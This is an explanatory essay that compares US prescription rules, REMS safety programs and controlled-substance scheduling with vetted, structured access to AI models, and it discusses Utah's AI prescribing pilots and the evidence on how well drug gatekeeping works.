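# Prescription rules, REMS and drug scheduling as models for vetted access to AI

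## Background: permitting a dangerous product for some users only

United States law sorts medicines by how freely people may buy them. Anyone can buy aspirin off the shelf. An antibiotic requires a doctor's order, and for a small group of drugs the doctor, the pharmacy and the patient may all have to enroll in a safety program before the patient can get the drug. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have similarly begun to reserve their models' most hazardous abilities for users who can prove who they are or what work they do. Both arrangements rely on a gatekeeper, a person or body whose approval the user needs. Both are used because the product helps many people but can gravely harm some, so a ban and unrestricted sale both seem wrong.

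Between 2004 and 2006, the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab (brand name Tysabri) was sold by ordinary prescription, withdrawn, and then returned to the market with restrictions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 2004. The manufacturer withdrew it three months later, after three patients in clinical trials developed a serious viral infection of the brain, according to the FDA's *Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006). Two of the three died. But studies had found the drug about twice as effective as the available alternatives at preventing relapses, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*, and a panel of FDA advisers voted unanimously to bring it back.

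The FDA agreed in June 2006, with conditions. In its *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, the agency reserved the drug for patients with relapsing disease, mainly those whom other treatments had failed, and told them not to combine it with other immune-modifying drugs, because nobody knew enough about how a combination would change the risk. The manufacturer could supply it only through a restricted distribution program, TOUCH. The program was meant to determine how large the risk of infection was, which the FDA's *TYSABRI® Risk Minimization Action Plan* lists first, and to reduce infections.

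*The Limits of Risk and the Concept of the REMS*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes the FDA's definition of a safe product as one with "acceptable risks, given the magnitude of the benefit expected in a specific population". If safety is relative to a population, a regulator can sometimes make an unacceptable drug acceptable by changing who takes it and how, without changing the drug.

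Congress gave this approach a firmer legal basis in 2007, when it created the risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety program that the FDA can require of a drug's maker beyond ordinary labeling. The strictest parts of a REMS are called "elements to assure safe use" (ETASU) and include prescriber certification, patient registries and tests before dispensing. In the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the heading over these elements refers to "drugs with known serious risks that would otherwise be unavailable", so the legal comparison is between restricted sale and no sale. Critics who compare a REMS with unrestricted sale are asking a different question, but often a fair one, since the FDA may misjudge whether a drug needed the restriction.

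### The levels of drug control

The American system comes from two statutes. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale, whether it needs a prescription and whether it needs a REMS. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 adds separate controls for drugs that people may abuse or become dependent on, and sorts them into five classes, or schedules. Schedule I is the strictest and Schedule V the mildest. The lower five rows of this table draw on *Drug Scheduling*, in which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) defines each schedule and lists examples.

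| Level, loosest first | Why a drug sits there | Familiar drug |
|---|---|---|
| Over the counter | People can use it safely without a practitioner | Aspirin |
| Prescription-only | Unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision | Amoxicillin |
| Prescription with a REMS | Benefits outweigh risks only with an added safety program | Isotretinoin, for severe acne |
| Schedule V | Lower potential for abuse than Schedule IV | Robitussin AC, a codeine cough syrup |
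| Schedule IV | Low potential for abuse, low risk of dependence | Xanax |
| Schedule III | Moderate to low potential for dependence | Ketamine |
| Schedule II | High potential for abuse, but an accepted medical use | Adderall |
| Schedule I | High potential for abuse and no accepted medical use | Heroin |

The order only roughly tracks strictness. Isotretinoin, which requires enrollment and testing, may well be harder for a patient to get than Xanax. The schedules also don't rank drugs purely by danger. Cocaine is in Schedule II because it has an accepted medical use, and Congress excluded alcohol and tobacco from the Controlled Substances Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) points out.

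Because the FDA and the DEA work under separate statutes, a drug can be subject to both agencies' controls. OxyContin, a long-acting form of the opioid oxycodone, is prescription-only and in Schedule II. *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (Thaul 2012) reports that by 2011 the FDA had also set up a single REMS for all long-acting and extended-release opioids, including OxyContin. Beyond the prescription requirement, isotretinoin has only a REMS and Xanax has only a schedule. Most prescription drugs have neither. The DEA has estimated that controlled substances account for only 10 to 11 percent of prescriptions.

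An FDA-approved product is either prescription or nonprescription, because the law has no category between them. Doctors cannot prescribe a Schedule I drug for ordinary treatment, because people may lawfully make, dispense or possess such drugs only within federally approved research.

A drug's schedule depends on the product and how it is sold as much as on the molecule. Tylenol tablets with codeine are in Schedule III, while cough syrups with a low concentration of codeine are in Schedule V. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved marijuana products with FDA approval or under a state medical license to Schedule III. It left the rest in Schedule I pending a hearing, in which the DEA filed its final brief that November (Angell, 2026, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*). The same plant is therefore in two schedules at once, depending on whether the product has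 approval or a license. An AI developer does something similar when it offers one model on two sets of terms.

Several bodies share the work of running these levels:

- The FDA reviews drugs before sale, sets the prescription requirement and imposes REMS.
- The DEA, an agency of the Justice Department, places drugs in schedules and registers the businesses and professionals who handle them.
- State licensing boards decide who may practice medicine or pharmacy, an area over which the FDA has no authority.
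- Manufacturers propose each REMS, run it and report to the FDA on whether it is meeting its goals.
- Pharmacies dispense the drug, and under some REMS they must first verify that the prescriber holds a certificate, that the patient has enrolled and that a laboratory test has come back.

Once the FDA has approved a drug, a licensed physician can usually prescribe it for any purpose, including purposes the FDA never reviewed. A REMS is one of the few ways a federal agency can restrict that choice.

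### Structured access to AI models

The AI counterpart takes its name from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which described an "emerging paradigm" for releasing AI systems. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service, with limits on who may do what, instead of giving them the model itself. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through its own servers. OpenAI treated some uses (such as pulling keywords out of a passage) as generally safe, prohibited others (such as spam), and judged a middle group (such as writing social media posts) case by case.

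Shevlane distinguishes two sets of controls, and the scheme needs both. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the software or the access procedure. To prevent a model's use in medical diagnosis, for instance, the developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want the model for that purpose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing those limits by retraining the model or building a copy. Without them, anyone with the model's files could remove the use controls.

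An AI model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Shevlane compares access to the tool with a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. A developer that hands over the file can't limit its use in this way, because a user who knows enough to do beneficial things with it generally knows enough to do harmful things too. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model without restriction, while everyone else couldn't use it at all. A developer also can't take back a file it has shared, whereas it can withdraw a capability from a service overnight.

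Vetted access differs from both general release and open-weight release. Under general release, everyone who opens an account gets the same abilities on the same terms. The developer doesn't check customers beforehand, but it keeps the model on its servers and can expel abusers, so a general release with enforced rules is a weak form of structured access. Under open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Restrictions introduced later can't control access to those copies.

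Vetted access is the form of structured access that most resembles drug control. Users must prove their identity, role or purpose before they can use certain abilities, often through tiers with different entry conditions. Developers now run vetted tiers for cybersecurity and biology, where knowledge is often dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's published safety approach, proposes restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted user groups and use cases.

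An AI developer that keeps its model on its own servers has one advantage over a pharmacist as a gatekeeper, because it can monitor every request and cut off a user halfway through a project. A pharmacist loses sight of pills after dispensing them, and diversion, the movement of a legally supplied product to people or uses the rules do not allow, can begin as soon as they leave the pharmacy. Diversion can still happen with AI through a shared password or a dishonest employee at an approved laboratory, or because someone passes on what the model wrote.

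### Whom a gate protects

Drug gates differ in whom they protect, and this affects how much of their record carries over to AI.

Most REMS protect the user. With natalizumab, the patient may get the brain infection. The FDA's *What's in a REMS?* gives the example of periodic eye checks for patients on a drug that can damage vision. Other REMS protect a third party, such as a fetus. If a drug can cause birth defects, a patient who could be pregnant may have to show a negative pregnancy test before the pharmacy dispenses it. Scheduling mainly protects the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protects consumers from unsafe or ineffective products, while the Controlled Substances Act restricts the distribution of dangerous substances to prevent misuse.

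A user's reason to cooperate depends on whom the restriction protects. A patient whose own eyesight is at risk benefits from answering the doctor honestly and showing up for the test. A patient who must take monthly pregnancy tests usually wants to avoid harming a fetus too, but may find the tests pointless if she knows she cannot be pregnant. When the restriction protects the public, the person asking for access may be the danger. That person has a strong reason to lie, and an informed-consent form does not protect the people he might hurt. The Controlled Substances Act therefore combines its registration system with criminal penalties for trafficking.

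Vetted access to AI is mostly meant to protect the public. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and they call such a user an adversary. A developer's enrollment forms and training modules may look like a REMS, but their purpose is closer to that of scheduling. Evidence that certification improved the habits of well-meaning doctors would therefore be weak evidence that it stops impostors.

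REMS and scheduling overlap somewhat in whom they protect. The REMS statute counts abuse and overdose, "whether accidental or intentional", among the adverse events a program may address, so an opioid REMS can serve both patients and the wider public. Scheduling also protects users, since dependence is one of its criteria. It is therefore safer to consider each requirement's purpose individually than to infer it from the agency that imposed the requirement.

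### Four tests for a gate

One can compare access controls as different as a blood-test registry and an identity check for security researchers by asking four questions. Congress wrote a version of each question into the REMS statute.

**Do the restrictions reduce harm?** Congress directed the FDA to evaluate periodically, through an advisory committee, whether the elements of a REMS "assure safe use of the drug". A count of injuries is not enough to establish this, since injuries may fall simply because fewer people take the drug. Evaluators also need the number of users and, preferably, a comparison with a period or country without the restrictions. The effect on very rare harms is even harder to measure, because a year without a catastrophe is to be expected whether or not the restrictions work.

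Access restrictions can wrongly keep out people who need the product. The elements of a REMS must not be "unduly burdensome on patient access", and Congress singled out people with life-threatening diseases, people in rural or medically underserved areas, and people with functional limitations. Thaul records clinicians' long-standing objection that the prescribing requirements for isotretinoin denied the drug to patients who needed it. In AI, the people wrongly kept out are likely to include researchers without a well-known employer. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the question of how structured access programs can serve a diverse range of researchers and institutions without entrenching existing inequalities, and recommends standardized protocols for granting access.

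Congress told the FDA to minimize the burden of REMS on the health care system as far as practicable, by keeping requirements similar for drugs with similar risks and compatible with the ways pharmacies already buy and dispense drugs. For AI, Shevlane notes that hosting a controlled service may require more infrastructure than smaller developers, including many academic laboratories, can manage. He suggests a shared hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who gets which capabilities.

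A company that controls access to a product can use a safety rule against its competitors. Congress anticipated this and barred manufacturers from using the safe-use elements of a REMS to "block or delay approval" of generic versions.

Shevlane addresses the corresponding worry about AI, that structured access centralizes power in developers who also have a commercial interest in selling the service. He argues that open release lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and that the people who profit most from an unrestricted tool are often those who already hold power. An employee, for example, cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. This argument weakens the case for open release as a cure, but it does not show that developers can be trusted to control access. Shevlane proposes placing access decisions within a wider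 framework in which governments or independent civil society bodies set the standards.

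## Prescription-only status and the doctor as gatekeeper

Until 1938, doctors wrote prescriptions, but Americans could buy any drug except narcotics from a pharmacist without one. The rule that pharmacists may dispense certain drugs only on a licensed practitioner's order grew out of a labeling law.

### From labels to prescriptions

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required drug makers to put more information on their labels and let the FDA make exceptions. The economic historian Peter Temin (1978), in *The Evolution of the Modern Pharmaceutical Industry*, traces prescription-only status to the regulations on those exceptions, which allowed a drug to carry a shorter label if pharmacists sold it only on a doctor's order. According to *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, the agency first used this power within two months of the Act, when it began to identify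 drugs that no label could make safe for patients to take on their own. These included the sulfa drugs, the first effective treatment for a number of bacterial infections.

A sulfa drug had also helped get the Act through Congress. In 1937 a company sold one dissolved in the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol, and it killed more than a hundred people. Temin points out that the solvent was at fault. A prescribing doctor could not have detected it, so a prescription requirement would not have helped.

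Temin argues that the regulations changed who the drug companies' customers were. Most drug advertising had appeared in the popular press, but once most new drugs were prescription-only, companies increasingly aimed their marketing at doctors, who chose the drug but did not pay for it and often did not know what it cost. This made demand less sensitive to price, though Temin thinks patients would have paid a great deal for the postwar "wonder drugs" anyway.

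In *Revisiting 'The origins of compulsory drug prescriptions'* (1995), the historian Harry Marks disputes the view that the FDA created this market by arbitrary decree. Drawing on the agency's administrative records, he argues that industry initiated the 1938 regulations and the FDA agreed to them. He says people at the time understood why some drugs needed restricting, and that the FDA spent the next decade trying to stop companies from abusing the prescription label. The rules left room for abuse. The law excused a manufacturer from writing full directions if it decided to sell a drug by prescription only, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants to abolish prescription requirements. Companies therefore had a large say in whether a drug was prescription-only, and one company could sell by prescription the same drug that another sold over the counter.

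According to the FDA's *Time Line*, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Sullivan* in 1948 that the agency's jurisdiction extended to retail sales, which let it act against pharmacies that sold barbiturates and amphetamines illegally. Three years later Congress wrote the prescription class into the statute with the Durham-Humphrey Amendment. One of its two sponsors, the future vice president Hubert Humphrey, had been a pharmacist. Marks regards the amendment as the manufacturers' version of the rule.

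The amendment makes a drug prescription-only if people can use it safely only under the supervision of a licensed practitioner. Congress named three possible reasons: the drug's "toxicity or other potentiality for harmful effect", the method of its use (which would cover a drug that has to go into a vein), and the "collateral measures" its use requires, such as regular blood tests. Congress did not make clear whether harm to society counts as a harmful effect, and lawyers argued the point when the FDA considered letting pharmacies sell Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription.

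### What the doctor adds

A person with a sore throat can't easily tell a bacterial infection, which an antibiotic can cure, from a viral one, which it can't. A doctor can examine the throat and order a test. The doctor chooses a dose that suits the patient's age, kidneys and other medicines, and can see the patient again to check whether the drug is working. Each visit leaves a record that another doctor or an investigator can consult.

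Doctors who prescribe recklessly also risk their living, because a state board can take away their license. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the authority to prescribe has until now required years of education, supervised training, standardized tests and a license.

All this vetting applies to the prescriber, and hardly anyone checks the individual prescription. Doctors are free to prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes and often do. Propranolol, a heart and blood pressure drug, is a common remedy for stage fright, for example. This freedom helps patients with rare diseases, for whom no company may ever run a trial, but it also lets a doctor act on a hunch. The pharmacist can catch a dangerous dose or combination but usually does not know the diagnosis. Apart from the extra certification required under some REMS, a doctor needs no special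 knowledge of a drug to prescribe it.

### Who must warn the patient

A manufacturer must normally warn the people who use its product. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, courts in most states hold that a prescription drug manufacturer meets this duty by adequately warning the doctor, who can then decide what the patient needs to know. The term "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a federal appeals case about a patient whose eyesight the drug chloroquine had damaged. The judges reasoned that a properly warned doctor would have had an excellent chance of preventing the injury. Sterling lost because it had not warned doctors properly.

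The doctrine assumes that patients leave the choice of drug to their doctors and that manufacturers have no practical way to reach patients themselves. Both assumptions became harder to defend once companies began advertising prescription drugs to the public. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered Norplant, a contraceptive implant that Wyeth had marketed directly to women. It ruled that a company that advertises a drug to consumers cannot rely on the doctor alone to warn them. The court softened this exception to the doctrine by presuming that a warning was adequate if it met the FDA's requirements.

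West Virginia's highest court went further in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007) and rejected the doctrine for prescription drugs altogether, partly because of such advertising. The state's legislature restored it by statute in 2016, and most courts elsewhere still apply it. A company can shift its duty in this way only if an independent professional stands between it and the user, and an AI developer that vets its own customers has no such professional.

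### Peltzman's comparison of countries

The value of a doctor's advice does not by itself justify a law compelling people to seek it. The economist Sam Peltzman writes in *By Prescription Only ... or Occasionally?* that he began to wonder about this compulsion on a visit to Santiago, Chile. Drugstores there filled their windows with drugs that Americans could get only with a prescription, often as the sale item of the week. Chile, like many countries, had a prescription law that nobody enforced.

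His study, *The Health Effects of Mandatory Prescriptions* (1987), used this variation. Rich countries all enforced their prescription laws and very poor ones could not, so Peltzman concentrated on middle-income countries between 1970 and 1980. He compared nine places that enforced the requirement, including Argentina, Spain and Japan, with thirteen that did not, including Chile, Mexico and Thailand. He classified them by surveying people and organizations familiar with drug retailing.

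If prescriptions prevent the misuse of antibiotics, fewer people should die of bacterial infections where governments enforce them. Peltzman compared infectious disease mortality in countries that did and did not enforce them, and found no statistically significant difference after adjusting for income and other factors. Before the adjustment, mortality in the enforcing countries was only a quarter of that in the others, but the enforcing countries were also richer.

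Average death rates from poisoning were about the same in countries that enforced prescription rules and countries that did not. But poisoning deaths tend to decline with wealth, and the enforcing countries were richer, so they should have had fewer. Peltzman estimated that enforcement had raised poisoning mortality by 50 to 100 percent.

He explains this by what people took. Enforcement did not change total drug consumption, but it raised consumption of the stronger drugs, those that are prescription-only in the United States, by more than half. Peltzman suggests that people who treat themselves cautiously avoid potent drugs they don't understand. If the law sends the same people to a doctor, the doctor prescribes something stronger. The doctor's advice makes the stronger drug safer, but not necessarily as safe as the weaker one they would have bought themselves.

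Peltzman calls his evidence "crude and tentative", and the poisoning estimate deserves particular caution. The raw rates did not differ, so the whole increase depends on whether he adjusted correctly for income, using data from only 22 places. If richer countries recorded poisonings more completely, some of the increase would reflect better records rather than more poisonings. Governments may also have enforced the law more strictly where drug abuse was already worse. A count of deaths also leaves out the relief from pain or disability that patients gained from stronger drugs, a benefit Peltzman acknowledges. It can also miss the slow spread of antibiotic resistance, which would harm people in every country.

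American history doesn't settle the matter either. Accidental poisoning deaths had already fallen by about two-thirds in the four decades before 1938, when patients were getting about a third of their drugs on a doctor's prescription without being required to. The death rate began to climb within a decade of the new rules and by the mid-1970s was more than twice its 1938 level. Peltzman attributes the rise mainly to the many powerful new drugs introduced after the war, rather than to the prescription requirement.

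The study is weak evidence that prescription requirements cause poisonings. It is better evidence against the assumption that they must save many lives, which Peltzman says American lawmakers never checked. His explanation also suggests a risk for any vetted-access scheme, since approval may reassure people who would otherwise have avoided the restricted product. Temin's history is similarly critical, but he favored only slightly freer drug markets, according to *A Hard Pill to Swallow*, Reason's review of his 1980 book.

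### How drugs leave the gate

A prescription-only drug can later become available over the counter. The statutory test is whether people can use the drug safely without supervision, and the answer can change as experience accumulates or someone writes a better label. Ibuprofen needed a prescription in the United States until 1984. To make this switch, a manufacturer typically has to show the FDA that consumers understand the proposed label and can correctly judge whether the drug is right for them.

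In March 2023 the FDA switched a nasal spray of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, from prescription to over-the-counter sale. The prescription requirement had suited this drug poorly, because the person who needs it is usually unconscious and someone else has to have it at hand. In July the agency did the same for Opill, the first daily contraceptive pill that Americans could buy without a prescription.

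The manufacturer knows the most about a drug's safety, but it may want to keep the drug prescription-only because it can earn more that way. The Cato Institute cites the allergy drug Claritin, whose maker opposed an over-the-counter switch in the United States until the patent expired.

Some drugs require a prescription only because a label isn't enough to ensure that consumers use them safely. A consumer can read that a cholesterol drug is unsuitable for people with liver disease and buy it anyway. In December 2024 the FDA completed a rule for such products, which it calls nonprescription drugs with an additional condition for nonprescription use. The manufacturer may propose a step that buyers must complete before purchase, such as a website or phone app questionnaire about other illnesses and medicines that blocks the sale if the answers show a danger. The same drug can remain available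 by prescription for people who fail the screening or prefer to see a doctor. The rule took effect in May 2025 after postponements.

A product sold this way is legally nonprescription, although it may be harder to get than aspirin. The screening step replaces the doctor's questions but not the examination, and it works only if buyers answer truthfully. It is reasonable to expect truthful answers when lying would endanger mainly the buyers themselves.

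### Utah's prescribing software

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Nolla says that no state regulator had authorized this before, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Adults verify their identity, consent, fill out a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month.

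The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the software may prescribe only low-risk topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order oral drugs, including isotretinoin, and it must block or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the software can choose only among preapproved treatment pathways, so it lacks a doctor's freedom to try a drug for an unapproved purpose.

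Physicians review less of its work as the pilot proceeds. The patient numbers below are Nolla's, as ABC News reported them.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two Utah-licensed physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | Physicians check at least 10 percent of cases each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

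To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. A severe adverse event at any stage sends it back to full human review. These conditions are sensible, but the samples are small. If none of the first 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 percent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. The risk from acne creams is surely far lower, so the system would probably meet the safety condition even if it prescribed rather badly. Agreement with physicians is more informative, but it doesn't show that patients get better.

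An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions, has moved more slowly. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of the software's recommendations in the first five months, based on a small sample. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The board's head, speaking for himself, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he and his colleagues had learned of the program from the news. The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the state. The state has also tightened its agreement with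 Doctronic, which now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medications, rather than 250 in total, before the pilot can move to its second phase.

Utah still formally requires a human doctor. Every prescription is issued under the license of a supervising physician, who by the third stage may have looked at only one in ten of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to carry malpractice insurance or set aside its own funds to cover claims, and bars it from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. The software has no license to revoke, but the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, a power that licensing boards do not have over doctors' licenses.

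The arrangement may still conflict with federal law. A state can waive its own rules but not the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology. She asks whether the software is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission, and whether anyone but a licensed human can issue a prescription. Durham-Humphrey requires the supervision of a practitioner "licensed by law", and Congress had people in mind when it wrote that. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI systems qualify as prescribers, according to the law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

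## Controlled-substance scheduling: setting the tiers and closing the supply chain

A prescription requirement controls a drug only at the point of sale. For drugs that people may abuse, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 also controls everyone who handles them, from the factory to the pharmacy. The drug's schedule determines how tight those controls are.

### How a drug gets its schedule

To schedule a drug, the government must make findings on its potential for abuse, whether it has a "currently accepted medical use" in the United States, and how dependent it can make people. Schedules II to V all require an accepted medical use and differ in the other two findings. Schedule I requires findings that the drug has a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use, and no accepted safety even under medical supervision.

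A drug with no accepted medical use and only a modest potential for abuse fits none of these definitions. If the DEA controls such a drug at all, it puts it in Schedule I, although the law professor Robert Mikos argued in 2024 that it doesn't have to use Schedule I. Congress left the key terms undefined, and the DEA has long interpreted them strictly, according to Kreit's *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (2026). According to a Bureaucracy Times blog post, *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2026 that the FDA had never defined "potential for abuse".

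To reach the findings, officials weigh eight factors:

- the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
- the scientific evidence of its effects on the body
- the state of scientific knowledge about it
- the history and current pattern of its abuse
- the scope, duration and significance of that abuse
- the risk to public health
- how dependent users may become, physically or psychologically
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control, meaning a chemical from which people make that drug

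The Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) share the work of scheduling drugs. The Attorney General has the power to schedule drugs and delegates it to the DEA. Before proposing a rule, the DEA must ask HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation and a recommended schedule. Within HHS, the FDA's Controlled Substance Staff has assessed drugs' abuse potential since 2000, according to FDA (2022). If HHS recommends against controlling a drug, the DEA cannot control it. Otherwise, the DEA publishes a proposal, takes comments, holds a hearing if an affected party asks for one, and issues the final rule.

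Congress deliberately split scheduling authority between the Attorney General and the health department. The law professor Mason Marks recounts in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (2025) that the Nixon administration's first draft of the bill gave the Attorney General sole authority. Doctors and pharmacologists objected to police officials making medical judgments, and the House rewrote the bill to make the health department's scientific recommendations binding.

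The full process can take years, so the law lets the DEA act faster against an "imminent hazard to the public safety". It can put an unapproved drug in Schedule I on 30 days' notice, after considering only the pattern of abuse, its scope and the risk to public health. It must consider any comments from HHS but doesn't need HHS's recommendation. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one year.

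In February 2018 the DEA used this power against a whole family of chemicals related to the opioid fentanyl, which it defined by their structure, according to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). Traffickers had been altering the molecule slightly to get around the law. The family could include up to 24 million substances, too many to evaluate one by one, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026). Congress kept extending the order and made it permanent in July 2025. Scheduling by structure closes the loophole, but it also puts untested substances in the strictest tier, even though a small chemical change can make an opioid harmless.

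### Hydrocodone moves up a schedule

Hydrocodone is an opioid painkiller that products such as Vicodin combine with a milder drug, usually acetaminophen. In 1970 Congress put hydrocodone itself in Schedule II but its low-dose combinations in Schedule III. A physician petitioned the DEA in 1999 to move the combinations to Schedule II. The DEA asked HHS for an evaluation in 2004, and in 2008 HHS recommended keeping them in Schedule III. In 2009 the DEA sent HHS new data and asked for another evaluation.

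By then doctors were prescribing hydrocodone combinations more often than any other drug in the country. A panel of FDA advisers voted 19 to 10 for the move in January 2013, and HHS reversed its recommendation that December. The dispute was about abuse and dependence, since the FDA's approval of the products for pain and cough had already settled the question of accepted medical use. HHS concluded that hydrocodone combinations could cause severe dependence and that people abused them much as they abused oxycodone products, which were already in Schedule II. The DEA proposed the change in February 2014, and it took effect on October 6, fifteen years after the petition.

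For patients, the main difference was refills. A doctor can authorize up to five refills of a Schedule III drug within six months, but none of a Schedule II drug. A 2016 study by Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton in *JAMA Internal Medicine* compared the year before the change with the year after. Pharmacies dispensed 22 percent fewer prescriptions for hydrocodone combinations, a drop of about 26 million, and 16 percent fewer tablets. Lost refills accounted for about three-quarters of the drop in prescriptions. Prescriptions for other opioids rose by about 5 percent, so some patients probably switched. Opioid prescribing had peaked in 2012, so part of the drop might have happened anyway. But the fact that most of it came from refills suggests that the rule caused much of it.

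Some doctors adjusted by prescribing more the first time. Habbouche and colleagues (2018) studied surgical patients in Michigan and found that the average first opioid prescription grew by about seven hydrocodone tablets or their equivalent after the change. Refills became less common, and the total amount patients received in the month after surgery did not fall significantly. The rule was meant to reduce the supply of pills, but it may have left these patients with more unused ones.

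The change may also have pushed some buyers toward illegal sellers. A 2018 *BMJ* study by Martin and colleagues, which Mason Marks cites, tracked sales on hidden online drug markets. By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7 percent of drug sales by US sellers, compared with the 6.7 percent predicted from the earlier trend. Sales of prescription sedatives and stimulants showed no such jump, nor did sales of prescription opioids from other countries. These differences make coincidence less likely, but the study measured shares of a small market and cannot show how many former patients bought there.

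### The closed supply chain

The DEA describes the distribution of controlled drugs as a closed system, in which a drug should pass only between parties that the agency has registered or the law has exempted. Importers, manufacturers, distributors and health professionals must register, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026). Pharmacies and researchers must also register. Registrants lock up their stock, count it at least every two years and record what comes in and goes out. A doctor needs a state license before registering, and the DEA can refuse or revoke a registration that would be against the public interest. Patients don't register, so the closed system ends once they receive the drug.

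Some of the controls apply only to the upper schedules.

| Control | Schedule I | Schedule II | Schedules III and IV | Schedule V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual production quota | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Special DEA order form for transfers between registrants | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prescriptions | Not allowed | No refills | Up to five refills in six months | Refills as the prescriber authorizes |

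Each year the DEA sets a national quota for every Schedule I and II drug and divides it among manufacturers. The quotas are supposed to limit the amount available for diversion while leaving enough for medicine and research. After shortages of painkillers and stimulants became more common, GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2015) examined how well the DEA managed the quotas. It found that the agency had missed its own deadlines for setting quotas every year from 2001 through 2014. The agency also lacked performance measures to show whether the quotas met estimated needs, and it could not exchange companies' confidential information with the FDA.

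Quotas are not always to blame for a shortage. After the stimulant Adderall began to run short in 2022, the DEA and the FDA said manufacturers had sold only about 70 percent of what their quotas allowed that year. But a national total can hide a quota problem, because one company may run out of quota while another leaves its share unused. In *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, Wosinska argues for moving responsibility for quotas from the DEA to the FDA.

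Order forms let investigators match a seller's records with a buyer's. Manufacturers and distributors also report their sales of the most tightly controlled drugs to a DEA database called ARCOS. Distributors must have a system for spotting suspicious orders and must report any they find. DEA rules define these as orders of unusual size or frequency, or orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. Pharmacists may not fill a prescription that they know has no legitimate medical purpose.

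States run the last of the controls, prescription drug monitoring programs. These collect pharmacies' records of the controlled drugs they dispense, so that a doctor can check whether a patient is already getting opioids elsewhere. Buchmueller and Carey (2018) studied the programs' effect on Medicare patients, most of them over 65. In states that required doctors to consult the database, the share of opioid users with prescriptions from five or more doctors fell by about 8 percent. The researchers found no effect on signs of misuse in states that offered the same data but did not require doctors to check it, and few doctors there did.

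### What the system missed in the opioid crisis

Registered companies and doctors supplied the pills that began the opioid crisis. Between 2007 and 2012, distributors shipped about 780 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills to West Virginia, a state with fewer than two million people, as the reporter Eric Eyre revealed in the *Charleston Gazette-Mail*. In two years, nearly nine million of them went to one pharmacy in Kermit, a town of about 400. The pharmacy, its suppliers and the manufacturers were all registered with the DEA, which had the shipments in its database.

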